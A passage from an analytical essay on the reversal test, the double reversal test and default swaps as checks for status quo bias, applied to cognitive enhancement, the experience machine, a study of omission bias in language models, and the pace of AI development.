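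The four defences omit another way to meet the burden, which is to appeal to human trial and error. If doctors have tried higher and lower doses of a drug and settled on the present one, that explains why either raising or lowering it would do harm. Opponents of cognitive enhancement cannot use this defence, since nobody has tuned human intelligence in this way, but it matters for public policy. Bostrom and Ord noticed that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy, and suggested that people are less biased there because they have more experience of changing it. Governments may also have moved some taxes up and down often enough to end up near a local optimum, though a tax rate can also survive because opposing lobbies are equally strong.

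### Costs that come with any change

A more serious gap in the test is that change itself can do harm that depends on how far we move from the present value, whatever that value is. Suppose a change *d* has the effect *sd* − *k*|*d*|. The first term is the ordinary benefit or harm, which reverses when the direction does. The second is the harm of moving at all, which is the same in both directions. If *k* is greater than the size of *s*, any change in either direction is bad, however small it is and wherever we start. The present value is then a local optimum, but any other starting value would have been one too. The objector therefore has no coincidence to explain, and the claim that local optima are rare doesn't count against the objection.

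Some transition costs count against change in either direction. So does any reason to preserve existing valuable things even when better replacements are available, which is not among the four defences. Bostrom and Ord found another such case, which involves inequality. If only the wealthy could afford to become more intelligent, someone might object that this would increase inequality. Bostrom and Ord can ask the objector whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, because a rise and a fall have opposite effects on equality for people who are already well off. But the question doesn't work for a person at the average level of welfare, because either a gain or a loss would move that person away from the average and increase inequality.

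Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, develops this difficulty further. Bostrom and Ord had quoted his earlier work as an example of opposition to enhancement, and he replied that a rise might be bad because it threatens equality and a fall because it threatens justice. In his view, the test wrongly treats these two harms as the same. But the test doesn't have to assume this. Too much salt and too little salt spoil a soup in different ways, and there is still a best amount. The objector has to explain why two unrelated harms happen to balance at the present level, unless one of them comes with any change at all.

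He also appeals to loss aversion, citing the economist Richard Layard's figure that a loss affects people's happiness twice as much as a gain. If a change brings gains of 10 and losses of 6, and losses count double, the total is 10 − 12 = −2. The opposite change brings gains of 6 and losses of 10, for a total of 6 − 20 = −14. Both changes are bad even if the starting point isn't special.

This is a good objection as long as people keep feeling the loss, but Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. Once the extra pain has faded, the first change is worth +4 for as long as its effects continue. The pain then looks like another transition cost, and people born after the change may not feel it at all.

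### Separate parameters and inherited caution

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complains that Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement. He also thinks they put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Someone who warns about global warming has to produce evidence that the threat is real, but here anyone who declines to prepare for a speculative technology has to show that she isn't biased.

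The charge of a false choice is unfair, because Bostrom and Ord discuss several other positions and accept one of them in the case of height. The complaint about the burden is also somewhat misplaced, because the test applies only to someone who has already judged that the consequences would be bad. It places no burden on someone who thinks the technology is too remote to be worth judging, which is roughly Nordmann's own view.

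His better point is in a footnote, where he denies that a human being is a collection of parameters that can be optimised separately. A defender of the test can answer that the test covers overall consequences, so the effects of higher intelligence on mood, memory or anything else already count. That answer is correct but incomplete. Parameters that have adjusted to each other will all look well placed when we vary them one at a time, so optima of this kind are common among them. For example, a larger or smaller heart would be bad in the same body, but a larger heart in a larger body might do well.

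Whether raising intelligence alone would upset the balance among a person's traits is an empirical question. Education improves people's ability to think, and hardly anyone complains that it upsets this balance. This is some evidence that intelligence can rise a little by itself without doing damage, though a genetic change might work differently.

In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends the bias itself, arguing that dislike of change is an inherited caution. It survived because untested actions can have unforeseen consequences, while long-established habits rarely lead to catastrophe. This caution is valuable for its effect across many decisions, and its value may not be visible in any single one. If people can't explain why they refuse a particular change, that therefore does not prove they are mistaken, and Janhonen finds it unclear who should bear the burden of proof.

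Bostrom and Ord could agree that it isn't indisputable evidence, since they infer only a suspicion. The larger problem with the defence is that a disposition can serve us well on average and still mislead us in cases we can recognise. Students in the 1988 investment experiment liked municipal bonds more when they imagined inheriting them from a great-uncle, and it is hard to see how any ancient wisdom could have justified that preference. No example could count against the value of caution if its defenders never had to show that it helps in a particular case.

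Asking why we haven't already evolved a trait is a better way to respect inherited caution, because we then know what to look for. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the writer G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know what it was for. Janhonen's conclusion is also milder than the argument for it, since Janhonen prefers slow change to rapid change but doesn't oppose change altogether. The reversal test is strongest for small changes, so a cautious person could accept a slight rise in intelligence, see what happened, and only then consider another.

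### When to use the test

Four conditions should hold before anyone relies on the test.

1. The dispute is about more or less of one thing. Intelligence and length of life can at least roughly be put in order, and so perhaps can the speed at which a technology develops. A choice between two quite different school systems cannot, although the number of hours that children spend in school can.
2. The change is small compared with the likely distance between good values. If somebody proposes a large change, ask about a small step in the same direction first. An objector who would welcome the small step isn't defending the status quo, and the argument is then about where to stop.
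3. The opposite change really is an opposite. It has to reverse the effects that the objection relies on, as well as moving the number the other way. If the objection is that people would have to rebuild their institutions, both directions may have that effect, and the objector has given a reason that the test alone can't defeat.
4. The judgements are about consequences only. Some opponents of genetic enhancement say that it is a form of tyranny by the living over the unborn, and a person can believe this whatever she thinks of the results. The test can still check any part of her case that does concern results. If it would be bad for parents to have more control over their children's traits, would it be good for them to have less? The philosopher Michael Sandel, who values being open to whatever child one gets, seems to think that it would, so Bostrom and Ord grant that he may pass.

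## The double reversal test and swapping the default

Someone can answer the reversal test by saying that any change in intelligence, up or down, would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test to find out whether that person would stand by this answer when the change happened by itself. Their example involves a poisoned water supply and a population whose average intelligence starts at 100.

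1. A chemical gets into the water. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water to drink. It will cause mild brain damage that lowers the average to 95.
2. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by 5 points, enough to cancel the damage. Should people take it? Bostrom and Ord think they obviously should.
3. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. People will slowly recover from the damage but keep the effect of the therapy, so if they do nothing, the average will rise to 105.
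4. Should they prevent the rise, perhaps by pouring more poison into the water or having brain surgery? Bostrom and Ord consider this absurd.
5. Leaving things alone has the same result as giving the therapy to people who had always drunk clean water. If it is good to let the average reach 105 in the story, there is a strong case for raising it to 105 in our world.

The same reasoning applies to long life. Suppose doctors slowed ageing to offset an environmental hazard that was shortening lives, and the hazard then disappeared. Hardly anyone would take up heavy smoking to bring life expectancy back down to its old level.

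### Keeping the level or leaving things alone

The story has two stages because "status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Someone who cared only about keeping the average at 100 would take the therapy and later put the poison back, while someone who cared only about not intervening would refuse the therapy, let the average fall to 95, and wait for it to recover. Most people would probably take the therapy and then not put the poison back, so neither preference explains both choices.

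However, loss aversion and omission bias together could explain both answers. People might take the therapy because they dislike losing what they have, and later leave the water alone because they dislike acting. The conclusion that 105 is better than 100 depends on the later answer, and omission bias makes that answer more likely because it requires people to do nothing.

To test for omission bias, suppose the therapy were a cheap daily pill instead of a permanent treatment. Once the poison had gone, people would have to keep taking the pill to stay at 105 rather than drift back to 100. If they would still choose to take it, omission bias can't be why they want to stay at 105. Most people probably would take the pill for intelligence, but the answer could differ for other traits.

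Bostrom and Ord's example of height shows that the double reversal test doesn't always favour change. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, we might have reason to take growth hormone. If the threat then passed, we might have reason to stop taking it, because extra height still wouldn't be worth the transition costs.

### Does the test already count costs and risks?

Bostrom and Ord say that the double reversal test already accounts for the four defences against the simpler test, which appeal to evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting views. If the present level were best, or if moving to a higher one weren't worth the disruption, we ought to want the poison back. Anyone who doesn't want it back, all things considered, has already judged those arguments too weak.

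The philosopher Christian Weidemann objected in 2009 that the test, though sometimes useful, can confuse, because for many enhancements the practical question may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs. The costs in the story do differ from those in our world. Let *B* be the long-run benefit of moving from 100 to 105, *A* the cost of adjusting to the change, *E* the cost of providing the therapy, and *R* the cost of preventing the rise when the poison disappears.

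- In the story, it is better to let intelligence rise if *B* − *A* is greater than −*R*, which means that *B* is greater than *A* − *R*.
- In our world, it is better to provide the therapy if *B* is greater than *A* + *E*.

Suppose that *B* is 10, *A* is 6, *E* is 5 and *R* is 3. In the story, letting intelligence rise gives 10 − 6 = 4, which is better than the −3 from preventing it. In our world, providing the therapy gives 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, so it isn't worth doing. The first result doesn't show that we should provide the therapy, because the people in the story had already paid for it to avoid brain damage.

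The gap between the two cases is *E* + *R*. Bostrom and Ord assume an affordable therapy, which keeps *E* small, but *R* is large in their example because poison and brain surgery are horrible. Some of the absurdity of step 4 may come from these methods rather than from the loss of intelligence. We can remove this effect by imagining a free and harmless pill that would return everyone to 100. Most people would probably still refuse it, so the argument about intelligence still holds.

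Weidemann's objection is stronger for enhancements with modest benefits. If a drug would improve concentration slightly and people disagree mainly about the cost of introducing it, they should estimate that cost directly, because the double reversal scenario omits some of it.

The adjustment cost *A* may differ as well. People in the story recover gradually, so schools and employers have time to adapt, whereas a new therapy might raise intelligence within a few years. The risk of side effects also differs. The effects of living in a cleverer society are equally unknown in both cases, but by step 4 people have lived with the therapy for many years and would know about any side effects that are slow to appear. Bostrom and Ord avoid this difference by assuming that the therapy is safe, which someone assessing a real treatment can't do.

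Bostrom and Ord consider two further differences. People in the story may have got used to the idea of the therapy and feel less discomfort about it, though they doubt that this effect could be large enough to justify opposing enhancement. Enhancing healthy people might also set a precedent that repairing damage does not. They reply that an objector would have to show both that this is much more likely than repairing damage to lead to further enhancement and that further enhancement would be bad.

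Bostrom and Ord test the claim that much greater intelligence would be bad by imagining a series of poisonings. Each time, people take a therapy to cancel the damage and end up cleverer when the poison disappears, until they are far cleverer than anyone today. Bostrom and Ord ask at which point it would have been better to leave the damage untreated or to keep the poison. This is a fair challenge to someone who says that all enhancement is bad, but a weaker one to someone who would stop at an IQ of 150. That person can accept the early steps, refuse a later one, and explain what goes wrong at that level.

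People in the story only have to let their intelligence rise, whereas we would have to act to raise ours, and Bostrom and Ord concede that this difference may matter morally. Someone who accepts gene therapy for repairing damage but objects to giving it to healthy people can therefore agree with every answer in the story and still oppose enhancement. Her answers would show that her objection isn't about the results, but they wouldn't show that it is wrong.

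### Swapping the default

The default swap is simpler and doesn't require a parameter that can be raised or lowered. You imagine that the proposed change is already in place and ask whether you would switch back. If you would reject the change now but would keep it if it were already in place, your preference seems to depend on which option is the default.

The best-studied example comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84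 percent of participants refused in one study and 71 percent in another that used a shorter version of the scenario.

Adam Kolber proposed swapping the default in 1994, by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried this on students. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program because of a mix-up, and asks whether you want him to unplug you. One group of 24 students was told nothing about their real lives, another was told that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

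Other researchers changed the scenario so that neither life was the default. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Most of his enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, made real life the default again and varied what would happen to people's relationships.

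| Scenario | Default | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | Real life | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard, no information about real life | Machine | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard, artist in Monaco | Machine | 24 | 50% |
| De Brigard, prisoner | Machine | 24 | 87% |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable | Neither | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, both lives equally happy | Neither | 81 | 10% |
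| Weijers 2018, simplified original | Real life | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers 2018, friends and family already in machines of their own | Real life | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they know, whether it is virtual or real, and that their reluctance to plug in is therefore no evidence that they value reality. He defended a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). His results only partly support his conclusion. About 84 percent should have left the machine if people cared about reality and ignored the default, and about 16 percent if they cared only about the default. When they knew nothing about their real lives, 54 percent left, which suggests that both may matter. The groups were also small. In a group of 24 students, a result of 50 percent is compatible with a true figure from about 31 to 69 percent.

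The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 percent of people chose reality in De Brigard's test, which makes the effect look bigger than it was. That figure comes from the prison version alone, and people have good reason to avoid prison whatever the default is. Rowland suggests that many people value reality but value pleasure more, which would explain why far more of them chose the machine when reality was a prison than when it was life in Monaco.

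Swapping the default often changes other things too. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a similar scenario in which you visit reality and find that nearly all your friends and family are in machines or don't exist. Your father is there, but he isn't the man you know as Dad. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this version than in Nozick's. They may simply want to keep the people they love. He accepts that this preference could be rational and argues that it would still help hedonists by showing that people can reasonably prefer the life they experience to a real one. He may be right, but a rational preference would not be an example of status quo bias.

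Weijers also notes that people who have seen computers crash may not trust an unfamiliar machine, while in the swapped version the machine has worked all their lives. Nozick's scenario rules out malfunctions, so Weijers thinks it is irrational to give them any weight. That may be right, but someone who worries about a malfunction is not accepting the terms of the thought experiment, which is a different mistake from favouring the default.

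Weijers later used the last two experiments in the table to test whether relationships explained most or all of the effect that he and De Brigard had attributed to status quo bias. Real life was the default in both, but the share choosing the machine rose by 26 percentage points when friends and family were already in machines of their own. This suggests that relationships matter a great deal.

He also broke down the difference of about 40 points between Nozick's original and the first Boris scenario. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and making neither life the default for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias, since you aren't giving up your own life. But even if we attribute both of the 12-point effects to status quo bias, it explains only a bit over half of the difference.

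Rowland objects that De Brigard's swap removes a bias towards reality only by introducing one towards the machine, a problem Weijers had also noticed. In Rowland's version, Boris has to choose between two new lives and will die if he chooses neither, so he can't keep his old life by doing nothing. Of the 81 participants, 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the study for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. This flaw probably doesn't invalidate the result, because participants explained their choices and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A bigger limitation is that Boris didn't have to give up anything to choose reality. Anyone who thought reality might matter even slightly had a reason to choose it, so the result doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up for it.

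The default probably affects people's answers about the machine, but much less than a simple comparison of Nozick's original with the swapped version suggests. A good swap needs a third version with no default, and relationships, risks and rewards must be the same in all three.

### Asking language models to reverse the default

If imagining the default reversed reduces bias, it might be useful to instruct AI systems that advise people to do it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tried this on language models in *OMIT the Action*, rewriting 680 moral dilemmas as pairs with opposite defaults. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is lying in the road in pain. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if you tell him to, and you must decide whether to tell him. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and you must decide whether to stop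 him.

The model saw the two versions separately. If it answers no to both questions, the deer lives in one version and dies in the other, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count two yeses as action bias, and one yes and one no as consistent, because the model's answers then lead to the same outcome each time.

To find difficult cases, they had another model answer the dilemmas from the standpoint of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. This selection raised the rate of omission bias, which averaged 30 percent across eight models on the selected dilemmas but about 17 percent on a random sample of all usable dilemmas.

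The rates ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. In all three families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. The difference was biggest for Llama 3.1, with 49 percent for the smaller model and 11 percent for the larger. Five additional models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6 and 25 percent. Most of the models tested were small or fairly old, so these figures may overstate the bias in the strongest current models.

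Lee and colleagues then compared direct answers with four other prompts. The figures are averages across the eight models, in percent.

| Prompt | No to both (omission bias) | Yes to both (action bias) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Argue against your tentative answer | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
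| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Imagining the default reversed increased omission bias and reduced consistency in all eight models. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started with the least omission bias, the rate rose from 6 to 68 percent.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps matters. Both prompts that backfired made the model give a tentative answer first. If it leaned towards inaction when unsure, its later reasoning may have mainly justified that answer.

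The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The model was instructed to judge the reversed version as a separate question, without carrying over its first conclusion, and then to give a final answer to the original. It was not instructed to compare its two judgements or explain any difference between them, which a person using a default swap is supposed to do. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this prompt but weaker evidence against default swaps in general, and it involved no human participants.

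The prompts that helped also had drawbacks. Among 517 cases in which a model had originally said no to both questions, thinking step by step produced consistent answers in 270 and left 174 unchanged. In the other 73, the model said yes to both instead. Stating a principle first reduced omission bias on average but raised it from 49 to 90 percent in the smaller Llama model.

Saying no to both questions isn't necessarily an error either. Someone who believes she shouldn't interfere with the deer or with her friend is applying a consistent principle to her own conduct, even though the outcomes differ. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't show whether acting or not acting is morally better.

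### How the three tests differ

| Test | What it holds fixed | What it can reveal | Who may fail it without being biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal test | The starting point, while the direction of change varies | An unexplained belief that the present value is best | Someone who thinks that any change would do harm, whatever its direction |
| Double reversal test | The final value, while the way of reaching it varies | An objection to a higher value that disappears when the value rises by itself | Someone who objects to the cost of the intervention, or to carrying it out, but not to its result |
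| Default swap | The two options, while the one already in place varies | A preference that changes with the default | Someone who would pay more to switch than the better option is worth, or who has formed attachments to what is already there |

Switching costs can easily make an unbiased person look biased in a default swap. Suppose the metric system is worth 5 units more to a country than the old system, and changing systems in either direction costs 8. A country should then keep whichever system it already has, so someone who favors the default in both cases is correct. We can check for bias by asking them which system a country with no measurements should adopt. If they say metric, they aren't attached to the old units as such, and the remaining question is whether 8 is a realistic estimate of the cost.

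The double reversal test can clear someone whom the reversal test wrongly makes look biased toward the status quo. If she objects to making people either taller or shorter because of the cost of altering buildings, she should also want to stop the growth hormone once the threat to height has passed. Wanting to stop it fits her stated reason, but if she would rather let everyone grow taller, the cost of altering buildings can't have been her real objection.

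All three tests can also miss a bias. Someone prejudiced against anything artificial might refuse to enter the experience machine and also insist on leaving it. She would pass the default swap because her prejudice leads her to reject the machine in both cases.

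## Applying the tests to the pace of a technology

To apply the reversal test to the pace of a technology, we can use its arrival date as the parameter. Someone who opposes a year's delay should say whether getting the technology a year earlier would be better, and someone who supports the delay should say whether later is always better. Many people can answer easily. An enthusiast may want everything sooner, and a supporter of delay may name a condition for ending it. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants nobody to build existentially dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to do it safely (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). But someone who rejects both an earlier and a later date has to explain why the present one is best.

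### A year earlier or a year later

Suppose that getting advanced AI a year earlier would raise the risk of a catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points, and getting it a year later would lower the risk by 0.10. These figures are made up, but the second is plausibly smaller because people would probably do the most useful safety work first. Let *w* be the largest increase in risk, in percentage points, that someone would accept to avoid waiting another year.

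- If *w* is above 0.12, she should want AI a year earlier.
- If *w* is below 0.10, she should want it a year later.
- Only if *w* is between 0.10 and 0.12 can she consistently prefer the present date to both.

A smooth curve through these figures gives a change in risk of −0.11*h* + 0.01*h*² when AI arrives *h* years later. If each year of waiting causes the same loss, we can work out which sizes of loss would justify rejecting larger and smaller changes in both directions.

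| Size of the change, earlier or later | Prices per year that justify keeping the present date |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.109 to 0.111 |
| One year | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Five years | 0.06 to 0.16 |

As with intelligence, the test is most demanding for small changes. A person can easily oppose both a five-year pause and a crash programme to get AI five years sooner, but opposing both a month's delay and a month's acceleration is much harder to justify.

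Changing the pace may itself do harm. If any intervention does as much harm as 0.05 points of risk, the range for a one-year change widens to between 0.05 and 0.17. That harm, if real, is a good reason to leave the pace alone.

Loss aversion would also widen the range. If losses count double, the extra risk from an earlier date counts as 0.24 and the year lost to a later date counts as 2*w*, so she will refuse both changes whenever *w* is between 0.05 and 0.24. This is a worse reason to refuse them, because the same year of AI counts once when she might gain it and twice when she might lose it.

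### The price of a year

Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argues that most of us are on the same side about AI, since we all benefit from a great future and from staying alive. Her post started an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. Matthew Barnett, whose list of moratoria was mentioned earlier, replied that people could agree on every prediction and still disagree about policy, because they differ over how bad it is to lose ageing parents whom faster progress would have saved. Several commenters then estimated the effects of a year's delay.

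Logan Riggs reasoned that because about 1 percent of people die each year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of doom by at least 1 percentage point. This assumes that AI would end nearly all deaths once it arrives, and that only people alive now count. Michael Dickens pointed out the second assumption, and Riggs agreed that valuing the unborn would drastically lower the required reduction. Riggs also thought that someone who cared mostly about their young children should accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or possibly 0.02, since young children rarely die in a given year.

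The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. He sets the threshold that high mostly because a war or pandemic during the delay might leave AI in worse hands. If deaths during the delay were the only harm from waiting, he would lower the threshold to 0.002 points. About 0.7 percent of people die each year, so the lower threshold implies that he considers an AI catastrophe roughly 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

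Oliver Habryka thought accepting a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner was a very aggressive view for a whole society to hold. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted that risk.

| Commenter | Price of a year, in percentage points of risk | Whose price it is |
|---|---|---|
| Riggs | 1 | His own, counting only people alive now |
| Barnett | Nearer 1 than 0.1 | Common sense, as he understands it |
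| Greenblatt | 0.1 | His own, including the danger of outside shocks |
| Habryka | Nearer 0.01 | Society's |
| Greenblatt | 0.002 | His own, if deaths are the only cost of delay |

With the made-up risks above, the first two figures in the table would favour speeding up, and the last two would favour slowing down. Only Greenblatt's 0.1 is at the very edge of the range that justifies keeping the present date. The highest figure in the table is 500 times the lowest, while the top of that range is only a fifth above the bottom, so it would be surprising if many people's values happened to support the present pace.

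Barnett inferred the common-sense trade-off from behaviour. Societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, which suggests to him that they care mainly about people alive now. Greenblatt answered that societies spend even less on preventing ageing, so the same method would show that people hardly mind dying of old age. He also doubted Habryka's estimate, since governments live with large nuclear risks that they could apparently reduce at some cost. Budgets are a poor test of whether a preference for the present pace is more than habit, because they are part of the status quo and may reflect habit themselves.

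Greenblatt suspected that status quo bias was affecting these judgements, and suggested that accepting 0.1 points of extra risk to gain a year might seem very different from giving up a year to remove 0.1 points. Habryka had considered the first trade and Riggs the second. If one person gave Habryka's answer when offered an earlier date and Riggs's answer when asked to accept a later one, the amount of risk she treated as equal to a year would be a hundred times larger in the second case, just because the direction of the trade had changed. She could defend this only by showing that the trades differ in some other way, perhaps because imposing a risk is worse than failing to remove one.

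Much of the disagreement was about facts, though. Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent, and doubted that a one-year pause would lower it much, because safety research depends on experience with the technology in use. Greenblatt thought that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half, or maybe a third. If we treat the two risks as the same and apply Greenblatt's estimate to Barnett's 4 percent, the pause would remove between 1.3 and 2 percentage points of risk, or roughly 0.7 to 1 point for each year of delay. Even someone who weighs delay against risk as Riggs does would find it hard to decide whether to pause.

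### Markets, races and outsiders

A defender of the present pace could say that competition has moved it toward the right level. Companies pay for refunds and lawsuits if they launch a product too early, and lose sales if they launch it too late. The usual launch date may therefore be about right for products that mainly affect the people who buy and sell them.

This defence is weak for AI because so many of the effects fall on people outside the companies that build it. If an AI system caused a global catastrophe, its maker's shareholders would bear only a tiny share of the harm, so the company has a reason to go too fast. It also has a reason to go too slowly, because it would collect only a fraction of what a cure for cancer is worth to patients, and the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

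Medical progress has sometimes been plainly too slow. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming saw what mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace uses the story to argue that economic forces are weaker than people think, but it is also evidence against the idea that these forces produce technologies at the right time.

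Races between states can produce a pace that none of them would choose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and they assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A simplified version of their game shows how the trap works. Suppose the states are evenly matched, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, which is worth −2 to both. The first state's expected results are then:

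| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| It races | 0.55 | 0.125 |

Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 0.125, though each would get 0.50 if both paused. If a catastrophe were worth −3, racing against a rival that pauses would bring only 0.40, less than the 0.50 from pausing together. A state that trusted its rival to pause would then pause too, but one that expected its rival to race would still race. In the full model, the size of one state's lead and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also matter. If states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each will pause even if the other doesn't.

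Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more stable. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The assumption of a 15 percent risk is contested, but the trap doesn't depend on that exact figure.

People inside the industry describe something similar. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing everyone down, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements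 if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Amodei admits that a company trying to lead on safety also speeds up the field by being ahead. Governments have not chosen a slower pace either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed one in September, President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

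This is good evidence that nobody chose the present pace because it is best. It is weaker evidence that the pace is too fast, because companies that agreed to slow down together might still ignore what patients lose by waiting. The pace is also too recent for anyone to have tested it. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed within about a year, the old and new paces can't both be best unless the best pace has also doubled.

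### An earthquake at the chip factories

A double reversal test of pace needs an outside shock that slows the technology. The following example is constructed for the purpose.

1. Without any shock, advanced AI will arrive in ten years.
2. An earthquake destroys the factories that make nearly all advanced AI chips. Production stops for two years, and nobody expects the factories to make up the lost output afterwards. If governments do nothing, people now expect AI in eleven years.
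3. Governments can offset the slowdown by paying for research into algorithms that need fewer chips. Should they do so, and bring the date back to ten years?
4. Two years later the factories reopen with enough extra capacity to make up the lost output after all. The earthquake no longer delays AI, but the better algorithms remain, so AI will arrive a year earlier than people expected before the earthquake. Should governments undo the offset, perhaps by restricting chip sales until the old date is restored?

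| Offset the slowdown? | Undo the offset later? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Earlier is better, so there is a case for speeding up now |
| Yes | Yes | The original date is best, which needs an explanation |
| No | There is nothing to undo | Later is better, or the offset isn't worth its cost |

The third row is a problem for some opponents of a pause. Suppose someone opposes a one-year pause because it would delay cures, but wouldn't spend anything to make up for the delay caused by the earthquake, even though the same patients would wait just as long. Her real objection may be to prohibition or to the officials who would enforce it. That could be a good objection, but it isn't about when the cures arrive.

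The earthquake case also helps distinguish an objection to delay from an objection to falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. That reason doesn't apply to an earthquake that cuts off everyone's chips, so someone who relies on it alone should accept the slowdown. If she would still pay to offset it, she must have another reason to think delay is bad. We could then suppose that only one country loses its chips and see whether her answer changes.

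Omission bias can distort the answers, as it can in the story of the poisoned water. We can check for this, as with the daily pill in that story, by supposing that the algorithms become useless unless governments renew the research grants every year. Governments would then have to act to keep the earlier date, which would slip if they did nothing.

An earthquake is only roughly comparable to a deliberate pause. It would also do harm unrelated to AI, so we have to imagine that hospitals and car makers can still get their chips. And people would have two years to adapt to scarce chips, during which they might learn something about managing without rapid progress.

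### More than one dial

The examples so far have treated pace as a single quantity, but the order in which technologies arrive also matters. Cars were on the road for decades before most of them had seat belts. Delaying both inventions by ten years would have left drivers unprotected for just as long, while inventing the seat belt ten years sooner would have saved many lives. Someone can therefore consistently want cars to arrive later and seat belts sooner, and she would have no good answer if asked whether "progress" should be faster or slower.

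Grace (2022) counts three different things as slowing down AI: reducing funding for the whole field, moving researchers from the most dangerous work to something else, and halting certain kinds of work until researchers are confident that it is safe. The second might not slow AI as a whole at all. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, suggest that with the right preparation, society could manage the risks of automated AI research while AI's capabilities advanced faster and spread more widely than they do today. We therefore have to apply the reversal test separately to AI's research on itself, safety research, and the use of AI in medicine.

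The stage at which a delay falls matters too. 80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using the existing chatbots exactly as they do today. The reverse is also possible. Anthropic and OpenAI both held things back in 2026, but not always at the same stage:

- Anthropic kept its model Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches.
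- OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, after it found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, as 80,000 Hours describes.
- OpenAI also halted the rollout of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- Anthropic postponed training its next model, though it released new versions of its existing ones that autumn.

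Withholding a finished model from customers delays its benefits to them. It may do little to delay more dangerous systems, because the company can still use the model for its own research. A pause in training has roughly the opposite effect, since customers keep what they have and the next model comes later. A year of withholding could therefore deprive customers of large benefits, while a year's pause in training could deprive them of almost none.

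### Nominal and effective delay

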